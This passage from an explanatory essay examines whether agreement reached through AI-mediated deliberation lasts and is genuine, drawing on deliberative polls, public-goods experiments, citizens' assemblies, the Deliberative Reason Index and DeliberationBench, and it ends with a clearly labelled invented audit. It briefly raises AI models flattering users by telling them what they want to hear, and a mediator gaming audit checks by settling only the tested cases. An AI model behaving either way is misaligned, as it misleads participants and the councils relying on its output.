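| Economy | +0.53 | +0.07 |
| Health care | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Environment | −0.13 | +0.07 |
| All 26 proposals | −0.27 | −0.09 |

About a third of the overall shift remained, although almost all of the small shift on health care did. The weekend may have had little to do with the remaining third, since Fishkin and colleagues report that the long-term effect appears to disappear when they compare participants with the control group.

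The average shift doesn't measure convergence, because conservatives tended to move left and liberals to move right, and these movements partly cancelled out. But both movements also largely reversed, as did the improvement in how people felt about the other party. This was a hard test for any agreement, because the participants had gone home to one of the nastiest election campaigns in recent memory.

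The participants' votes followed a different pattern. Just before the 2020 election, 463 participants (89%) and 710 members of the control group (84%) answered another survey.

| Voting intention, October 2020 | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 59.5% | 44.6% |
| Donald Trump | 31.3% | 40.8% |

People willing to spend a weekend discussing politics may already differ from other voters, so Fishkin and colleagues tried to predict each participant's vote from what was known before the event, including their opinions of both candidates. The predictions were accurate for most people but underestimated support for Biden among those somewhat left of centre. The researchers think the weekend made people more politically engaged. Participants followed the campaign more closely, were more likely to think their opinions were worth listening to, and learned more about who controlled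 Congress.

This is a lasting effect on behaviour, but it doesn't show participants acting on an agreement. The weekend was about policies, not candidates, and views on the policies had mostly drifted back. A researcher who checked only whether participants later behaved differently could easily have mistaken greater engagement for lasting consensus.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that fading opinions don't undermine a public consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think when they have just heard the competing arguments. Afterwards, memories fade and people return to their usual friends and media. This reasoning is a good defence of a one-off recommendation, but it works less well for a policy that depends on people's cooperation for years.

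The reasons people change back also matter. Suppose a woman endorses a 20 mph limit and opposes it six months later. If she has forgotten the accident figures, her earlier judgement may have been the better one. If a delivery driver has since told her about an important consequence that nobody mentioned in the session, her rating was weak evidence of acceptability from the start. A follow-up survey should record her reasons as well as her new position, because the position alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

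### A Hungarian poll whose effects mostly disappeared

In June 2008, 108 residents of Kaposvár in Hungary and the surrounding villages spent a weekend discussing unemployment and European integration. Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer interviewed 90 of them again a year later and compared them with 96 people who had been interested in the event but hadn't come, a better comparison group than the general public (*Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event*, 2015).

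Immediately after the weekend, opinions had changed significantly on half of the 20 questions. The share of participants who thought the government must provide jobs for everyone fell from 38% to 17%, but a year later it was 43%. Support for paying benefits to everyone in need rose from 53% to 80%, then fell back to 59%. Lengyel and colleagues credit the deliberation with a lasting change on only two questions. Testing 20 questions at the study's most lenient significance threshold would produce about two significant results by chance, although these two results met stricter thresholds.

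Without the control group, the results on both questions would be misleading. Support for higher government spending rose from 28% to 34% over the weekend and to 42% a year later, but the control group moved the same way, probably because of the financial crisis, so the rise is not good evidence of a lasting effect. On whether markets should be as open as possible, participants ended the year about where they had started, while the control group turned against open markets. The weekend may have kept participants from doing the same.

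A year later, participants were also less likely to say that the event had improved their knowledge or made them want to take part in public debate, and they gave more importance to the money they had received for coming. So the enthusiasm that organisers record on the last afternoon isn't a very reliable guide to what people will think of the process later.

What people learn in a deliberation sometimes lasts longer than their change of opinion. When Denmark held a deliberative poll in 2000 on joining the euro, support rose from 45% to 56% and opposition from 37% to 43%, as undecided participants took sides. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* reports that participants learned arguments against their own position as well as for it, and still knew them three months later. Lengyel and colleagues cite a follow-up in which the Danish participants had moved partway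 back towards their original opinions. People who remember the other side's arguments may find it easier to reach a new agreement, even if the old one has faded.

### Three months after an AI-assisted poll

A later edition of America in One Room, held in June 2023, dealt with voting and elections. Participants met by video on a platform that used AI. Equality by Lot's *The deliberative cure* (2023), a post on a blog about selecting citizens by lot, describes groups of ten in which the platform moderated the discussion, kept participation equal, intervened when people were uncivil, and helped them choose questions for the experts. The platform didn't write group statements, so its role was closer to the facilitators' in the charity experiment than to the Habermas Machine's.

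About three months later, the organisers again surveyed the 500-plus participants and a control group. Their follow-up report, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*, gives enough figures to check how much of each change lasted and whether the parties stayed closer together.

| Proposal or goal | Support before, after, and three months later | Share of the change that lasted | Gap between the parties at the same times (points) |
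|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people released from prison | 50%, 65%, 58% | 53% | not given |
| Make sure everyone who wants to vote can | 75%, 92%, 85% | 59% | 8, 3, 12 |
| Ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44%, 53%, 49% | 56% | 25, 24, 24 |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57%, 64%, 64% | 100% | 30, not given, 22 |
| Non-partisan chief election officers | 49%, 54%, 54% | 100% | 3, 4, 10 |

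These changes lasted much better than those from 2019. But the report includes only policy changes that were still significant three months later, so it omits any that had disappeared and makes the changes look more durable than they were. The follow-up also came after three months rather than ten, and people may hold on to a view about ballot audits more easily than one about immigration.

The last column is less encouraging. More people supported non-partisan election officers three months later than at the start, but the gap between Republicans and Democrats had grown from 3 points to 10. Both parties became more favourable to ranked-choice voting, and the gap hardly changed. Ballot audits were the only issue on which the parties clearly ended up closer together than they began. A lasting rise in support can therefore leave two groups as far apart as before, or further apart.

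The control group only answered questionnaires, so the study can't show what the AI contributed. Tessler and colleagues cite 2023 work by Gelauff and colleagues in which participants rated discussions on this platform about as highly as those with human moderators, but those ratings don't show which kind of moderation has longer-lasting effects.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found another way for AI to increase convergence. Some participants reflected on an issue with an AI before discussing it with other people. Discussion narrowed the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group under all three conditions, but it did so most among people who had first reflected with the AI. Opinions moved in a similar overall direction in every condition, which is some evidence that the AI didn't steer people. The researchers measured convergence from just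 before the discussion to after it, so the result doesn't show how long the convergence lasted.

### Why one-to-one persuasion is different

A conversation with AI can change people's beliefs for months. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand studied 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each explained the theory and the evidence for it, then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, compared with a control group that discussed something unrelated. The effect was just as large two months later.

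This is strong evidence that the conclusions people reach after talking to a machine aren't always superficial. But it doesn't show that agreement in AI-mediated groups would be as durable. A conspiracy theory is a factual claim, and the model could answer the specific evidence that made a person believe it. By contrast, people disagree about the voting age largely because of their values, and they may endorse a group statement on it without learning any new facts.

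Agreement in a group is also more fragile, because it depends on everybody. Suppose each of five people has a 90% chance of still accepting a statement after six months, independently of the others. The chance that all five still accept it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 33%. The real figure could be higher, since people who live near each other hear the same arguments, or lower, since many compromises depend on mutual concessions. For example, one resident might give up her demand for a lower speed limit on the main road because another accepts one outside the school. If he later changes his mind, she no longer has a reason to accept the compromise.

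### Talk and promises when cooperation is costly

Economists and psychologists use public-goods games to study follow-through. Suppose four people each get $10 and can put any amount of it into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with $20. If three contribute everything and the fourth keeps his money, he ends up with $25 and the others get $15. All four can sincerely endorse "everyone should contribute" and still have a financial reason to keep their own money.

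People cooperate much more when they can talk beforehand, even when nobody can enforce what they say. Daniel Balliet's 2010 review of experiments on this, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. AI mediators that work through private text therefore use the weaker medium, and participants in the Habermas Machine trials didn't write to each other at all.

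Promises seem to explain part of the effect. In *Explaining Discussion-Induced Cooperation*, a 1988 paper by John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and Robyn Dawes, promising was associated with more cooperation only in groups where every member promised. This suggests that unanimity can be valuable in itself, because people are more willing to contribute if they believe everybody else will. However, the experimenters didn't choose which groups promised unanimously, so those groups may have been more cooperative anyway.

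It may also matter who writes the promise. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg found in 2006 that free-form messages, many of which contained promises, made people more trustworthy in a game with money at stake. In their later experiment *Bare Promises*, players could send only a ready-made promise, which worked much less well. Endorsing a statement written by a language model is arguably more like ticking a ready-made promise than writing one's own. But participants in the Habermas Machine trials criticised the draft and saw it revised, which may have made them feel that the final text was theirs. An experiment could test this by having groups play a public-goods game after endorsing a text written by a machine, a human mediator or one of their own members.

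The charity groups described earlier divided real money, but it wasn't their own, so their decisions aren't evidence that people follow through when they have to give something up. Players in the laboratory games do have to give something up, but the games are usually over within an hour or two and the players are often strangers. The games show that agreement can affect behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence of whether residents would still be driving more slowly a year later.

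### From a proposal to a vote or a law

Most assemblies recommend actions that their members can't carry out themselves. In Ireland, 99 randomly selected citizens and a judge considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion. In 2017, 64% of the members who voted recommended allowing abortion for any reason, at least in early pregnancy. Parliament put the ban to a referendum in 2018, and 66.4% of voters chose to remove it. The two results are similar, but most voters hadn't taken part in any organised deliberation, so the vote doesn't show that the assembly persuaded them.

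A later Irish assembly proposed replacing the constitution's passage about women's duties in the home with an obligation on the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government's version said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families. In March 2024, about 74% of voters rejected it. Some opponents thought the new wording was too weak, while others had different reasons. The assembly's version was never on the ballot, so we can't tell from the result whether voters would have accepted it.

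France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had 150 members, drawn by lot, and produced 149 proposals in June 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass its proposals on "without filter", but he rejected three immediately, including a lower motorway speed limit of 110 km/h. Others became weaker before becoming law. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights where the train takes less than four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. A proposed change to the constitution failed because the two chambers of parliament couldn't agree on its wording.

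When the members met again in February 2021, they rated the government's response to their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average. This suggests that their agreement had lasted, because people who no longer cared about the proposals would have had little reason to be so dissatisfied. Some of the low ratings, though, may reflect anger at a broken promise rather than continued support for every proposal.

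A government may reject an assembly's proposal because of its budget, its coalition partners, an approaching election or industry pressure, reasons that have little to do with whether the assembly's members accepted the proposal. A proposal can also fail solely because of the voting rules. In 2004, an assembly in British Columbia voted 146 to 7 for a new electoral system. In the referendum that followed, 57.7% of voters supported it, but the rules required 60%.

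An institution's rejection of a proposal is weak evidence about whether the agreement behind it was genuine. Suppose that institutions adopt 30% of proposals that rest on genuine agreement and 20% of those that don't, and that an observer initially thinks both kinds equally likely. After a rejection, the chance that the agreement was genuine falls only from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.8), or about 47%. A rejection would be strong evidence against genuine agreement only if institutions nearly always adopted proposals that people genuinely agreed on.

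Adoption is weak evidence for the same reason. Adoption might even be more likely when an agreement is hollow, because a government can easily adopt a vague statement and leave the dispute for later. Success can also take a long time to show. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and other affected people in the United States helped redesign the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Practitioners and patient groups widely praised the result, but the process took 20 years, and a researcher who checked after two years would have recorded a failure. A better test than adoption is whether the people who made an agreement still accept it and do their own part.

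### An experiment that would test both

A direct test faces no large technical obstacle. Researchers could recruit residents who face a real local question, such as whether to pay for a speed display outside a school, and randomly assign them to groups with an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The human mediators would receive critiques and revise their drafts, as the AI does. Groups without a mediator would read one another's opinions and vote for a text by one member, so that every group ends with a statement.

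Each participant would then get $20 and decide privately whether to keep it or put it towards what the group had agreed. Half would choose at the end of the session and the other half six months later, because somebody who has already paid may stick to her position to seem consistent. After six months, the researchers would ask everyone for their current view before reminding them what they had endorsed.

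To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people who pay, the experiment would need about 385 people per condition if their choices were independent. But members of the same group influence each other, and a correlation of 0.1 between their choices would raise this to about 540. Allowing for 11% of participants dropping out, as in the 2020 election survey, brings it to about 610, or 122 groups of five. Three conditions would then need roughly 1,830 people, less than a third of the 5,734 in the original Habermas Machine trials. Comparing immediate with delayed payments as well would roughly double the total.

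If AI mediation produced higher ratings on the day but no more payments or agreement after six months, the extra endorsement would have made no practical difference to these groups. If its groups also paid more and kept their views for longer, that would be much stronger evidence for AI mediation than its modest lead over human mediators in the original trial. The researchers would have to work hard to reach people who don't answer the second survey. People who felt ignored by their group may be the least willing to reply, and the agreement will look more durable than it is if those who have abandoned it are missing from the results.

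## How can one check whether a reported consensus is real?

A council that receives a statement with 90% endorsement needs to know how well that figure reflects real consensus. Psychologists would call this a question of construct validity. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, trust or acceptability, and a measure is valid to the extent that it supports correct conclusions about the construct.

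Nobody can compare a rating with acceptability itself, so the check has to be indirect. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) summarises the standard approach, from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Theory implies what a good measure should correlate with (convergent validity), what it should be distinct from (discriminant validity), and how stable it should be across settings. A good measure of acceptability should therefore agree with other signs that people accept a statement, such as their continued support once they know what it would mean in practice. It shouldn't correlate with the statement's length or fluency. No single test is enough, but each rules out some wrong interpretations.

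*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two ways a measure can fail. It may capture only part of what it is meant to measure, as when people give a rating without knowing the consequences. It may also pick up something irrelevant, such as the "superficial fluency or verbosity" that AI can add to a text.

Endorsement ratings have passed one small test of this kind. When Bakker and colleagues left people's opinions out of the input, agreement fell but quality ratings barely changed, so people weren't agreeing just because the writing was good.

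Two measures can also agree because something else influences both. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which applies both tests to 56 AI benchmarks, acknowledges that a single dimension of general ability may drive scores on many of them, whatever each one is supposed to measure. Similarly, a participant who enjoyed the session may give high marks for agreement, quality and fairness alike. A useful check therefore needs evidence other than ratings from the same form.

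### Do people who share reasons also share preferences?

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) grew out of Dryzek and Niemeyer's work on meta-consensus. It doesn't measure how far people agree. It measures whether their agreement or disagreement about what to do matches their agreement or disagreement about the reasons. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, describe the procedure:

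1. Before and after a deliberation, each participant privately sorts about 20 to 40 statements of values and beliefs, called considerations, from "most agree" to "most disagree". Each also ranks a few policy options.
2. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate how closely the two people's considerations correlate, then do the same for their preferences. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.
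3. They measure the gap between these two correlations and combine the gaps for all pairs into a group score.

In the version that Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives, the formula amounts to

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations).

Here are two invented groups of three people discussing speed limits.

| | Correlations of considerations, by pair | Correlations of preferences, by pair | Average gap | DRI |
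|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided group | 0.8, −0.8, −0.7 | 0.9, −1.0, −0.9 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Unanimous group | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | −0.80 |

One member of the divided group ranks the options in exactly the opposite order to another member, but their reasons differ almost as much, so the group scores well. Members of the unanimous group all rank the options identically for nearly unrelated reasons, and score very badly. (Flechtner puts the lowest possible score at −1, but the formula can go lower. Two people with identical considerations and opposite preferences would score −3.)

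Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums, most of them small groups of citizens drawn by lot. It rose in 16 of them, and by 0.11 on average. The largest rise, from −0.07 to 0.49, was in a jury of 12 people in Queensland, Australia, who discussed what to do about a road through the Daintree rainforest. At first the jurors agreed fairly well about the considerations but not about the road. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this mismatch on misleading claims by both environmental and development interests.

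Only two of the studies had control groups that answered the survey without deliberating. In Uppsala, Sweden, the control group's score fell from 0.40 to 0.28, while two deliberating groups gained 0.19 and 0.24. Niemeyer and colleagues report that in an Australian study on genome editing, the control group gained 0.02 and the deliberating group 0.13. Answering the same questions twice is therefore unlikely to explain the gains, though the control groups had only 39 people in total.

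The design of the forum mattered a lot, and scores rose most where participants first got to know one another and worked out their own rules for the discussion. The Habermas Machine has no such stage, because participants never meet. The DRI can't be calculated from its trials, because that requires everyone to rate a shared list of considerations. Flechtner argues that participants' rankings of the machine's statements therefore leave open whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the model found a framing that everyone could tolerate. He doesn't claim that the second explanation is right.

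The DRI also distinguishes good reasoning from polite discussion. Flechtner reviews 1,980 runs in which groups of five language-model agents answered surveys from real citizens' assemblies, in most cases before and after a discussion. The agents' discussions scored 2.94 on an automated measure of discourse quality that runs from 0 to 4, and human discussions scored 2.98. But even when their instructions described good deliberation in detail, the agents' DRI rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for people. A transcript full of respectful, well-justified arguments is therefore weak evidence that a group has connected its reasons to its conclusions.

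But a low DRI doesn't prove that a consensus is fake. Sunstein defends agreements in which people want the same thing for different reasons, and the unanimous group above may have reached one, since its members could all sincerely accept a 20 mph limit. A council that only needs to set the limit has little reason to worry about the group's low score. The score would matter more if the group had to apply its agreement to new cases, where different reasons may lead to different answers.

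The score can also mislead in less obvious ways. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* stresses that the survey must include everyone's considerations and preferences. If a resident opposes the limit for a reason that isn't on the list, her preferences will look inconsistent with her answers. Scores from different surveys aren't strictly comparable, so no fixed number counts as a pass. A group's score can also rise because members leave. In one forum on climate change, the DRI rose after the most committed sceptics realised they wouldn't prevail and left. Anyone who reports a rise should therefore also report who left.

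### Do opinions move as they would in a deliberative poll?

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compare how AI changes people's opinions with how deliberative polls change them. They argue that if both push opinions in the same direction, there is some reason to think the AI's influence is legitimate. People can use this standard even if they disagree about which policy is right, as long as they agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to change minds.

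Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each hold a short text conversation with one of six models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed one of 12 policy topics, and the rest talked about travel. Everyone rated proposals on their assigned topic before and after the conversation. The researchers then compared the average change on each of 65 proposals with the change in one of four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023.

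Opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, both on American politics (p = 0.02) and on rules for chatbots (p = 0.01). People who had talked about travel showed no sign of this, so discussing the topic seems to have caused it. The p-values don't measure how strong the relationship is, and noise in both datasets probably makes it look weaker than it is.

But the conversations didn't bring people closer together. Averaged across the questions, the gap between Republicans and Democrats narrowed by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale in the polls but hardly changed (+0.03) after the conversations with AI. The overall spread of opinions fell in the polls and rose slightly after the conversations, though not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this. An AI can therefore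 match a deliberative poll's average effect without bringing opinions closer together, so a good result on DeliberationBench is not evidence of consensus.

The experiment also gives a reason not to rely on user satisfaction. Participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities, but the two models had very similar effects on opinions. Enríquez and colleagues point out that users may prefer validation and agreement to challenge and productive disagreement. A mediator that people enjoy using may therefore be no better at helping them deliberate.

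DeliberationBench could be adapted to group statements by giving an AI mediator the same proposals used in deliberative polls and comparing the opinion shifts in its groups with those in the polls. A large mismatch would be a good reason to investigate the mediator, but it wouldn't prove that the mediator had done something wrong, because deliberative polls are a contestable standard.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has limits. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is neutral. The method comes from Western liberal democracy, and people from other traditions may not accept its idea of desirable influence. An AI might also do better than the poll, for example by telling a participant an important fact that the briefing left out, and score worse on the benchmark as a result. Polls also go out of date, so *DeliberationBench* leaves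 out immigration and many other subjects where the relevant facts have changed since the last poll. These include some of the questions where a check on AI influence would be most useful.

Most of the opinion shift in the 2019 America in One Room poll, which supplies two of the benchmark's topics, had faded ten months later. A result that matches the poll therefore matches what participants thought on the last afternoon. This is a reasonable standard for detecting a biased mediator, but not for predicting whether residents will accept a policy for years.

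### An audit of a 90% endorsement

Neither yardstick can tell a council what to make of one particular statement, but five fairly simple checks can. **Everything in the following example is invented, including the results.**

A town has a speed limit of 30 mph outside its schools. An AI mediator works with 200 residents drawn by lot, and 180 of them (90%) give this statement at least a 5 out of 7:

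> Children should be safe on the way to school. We support a 20 mph limit outside every school when pupils arrive and leave, with fair allowance for people who drive for a living, and a review after one year.

The council hires an auditor, who gets these results.

| Check | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Participants apply the statement to cases | 4% think a parent may drive past a school at 26 mph at 8:40 a.m., and 51% think a courier may |
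| 24 residents who had objected that the limit would slow down working drivers look for their objection | 20 say the statement answers it, and 4 say it only mentions it |
| 16 residents who had objected that traffic would move to side streets look for their objection | 15 say it is missing, and 1 says the statement hints at it |
| 600 similar residents who took no part see either the original or a plain version of equal length | 71% endorse the original and 69% the plain version |
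| The auditor asks the participants again after six months | 176 reply, and 141 of them still endorse the statement |

The statement passes the check on specific cases for parents but fails it for couriers. The council can claim that participants who endorsed it support a 20 mph limit for ordinary drivers at school times. It can't claim that they agreed on a rule for people who drive for work, because about half of them take "fair allowance" to mean an exemption and the rest take it to mean something less. This check uses the same idea as the DELTA score, but with the real participants instead of simulated raters. If participants had split like this on every case, the 90% figure would have been evidence of little more than support for the wording.

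**Objections.** The auditor asks the people who raised each objection, since they know best what they meant. The council can't say that the statement took everyone's concerns into account, because the side-street objection has disappeared. Nine of the 15 people who said it was missing had endorsed the statement anyway, so nobody could have discovered the omission from the ratings. (Asking the writers also avoids a weakness of measures of minority coverage that score only which side a text leans towards.)

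Twenty people with the other objection say the statement answers it, but 19 of them also think it allows couriers to drive at 26 mph. They are satisfied because of a reading that about half the participants reject, and some of them will probably feel cheated if the council fines a courier. An auditor who ran only the second check would have recorded this objection as successfully answered.

**A plain version.** The auditor writes a dry version of the statement with the same proposals and length, but without the opening appeal to children's safety, and shows it to a random half of the 600 outsiders. Support for the two versions differs by two points, well within the margin of error of about seven points, so the council can say that polished wording doesn't explain most of the support. If the plain version had got only 50%, the council would have had to conclude that much of the endorsement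 depended on how the mediator wrote the statement. The check can't detect the effect of an ambiguity that both versions share, such as the phrase "fair allowance".

**People who took no part.** The gap between 90% support among participants and 71% among outsiders is too large to be chance. The council can claim that a clear majority of similar residents would endorse the statement on first reading, but not that nine in ten would. The gap doesn't show that the participants' agreement was false. They may have learned something that the outsiders don't know, which would make their judgement the better one, or they may have warmed to the text because they helped to write it. To investigate, the auditor could give another group of outsiders the information that participants received. If their support rose to about 90%, learning would be the more likely explanation.

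In a survey six months later, 80% of those who replied still endorse the statement. The 24 who didn't reply might all have changed their minds or might all still agree, so between 70.5% and 82.5% of the original participants still endorse it. The council can claim that most of the agreement lasted, but it can't keep quoting 90%, because at least 15 people have withdrawn their support even if everyone who didn't reply still agrees. The survey doesn't show whether anyone drives more slowly.

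Combining these results into a single score would be a mistake. A council that counted three rough passes out of five might go ahead, even though the failures concern specific groups and are quite easy to act on. It could instead ask the participants to decide what "fair allowance" means and to respond to the side-street objection, then repeat the first two checks on the revised text. In the meantime, it could introduce the limit for ordinary drivers, because the evidence for that part is fairly good.

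A single audit score would also give developers another target to optimize. Flechtner warns that a system optimized against a measure such as the DRI can pass while missing whatever the measure leaves out, and Hewitt and colleagues say developers shouldn't use DeliberationBench as a training target. The same applies to the five checks. If a developer knew that every audit would ask about parents and couriers, the mediator could learn to settle those two cases and stay vague about ambulances. The auditor should therefore write the cases after the statement is final, preferably with help from the people who objected to it.
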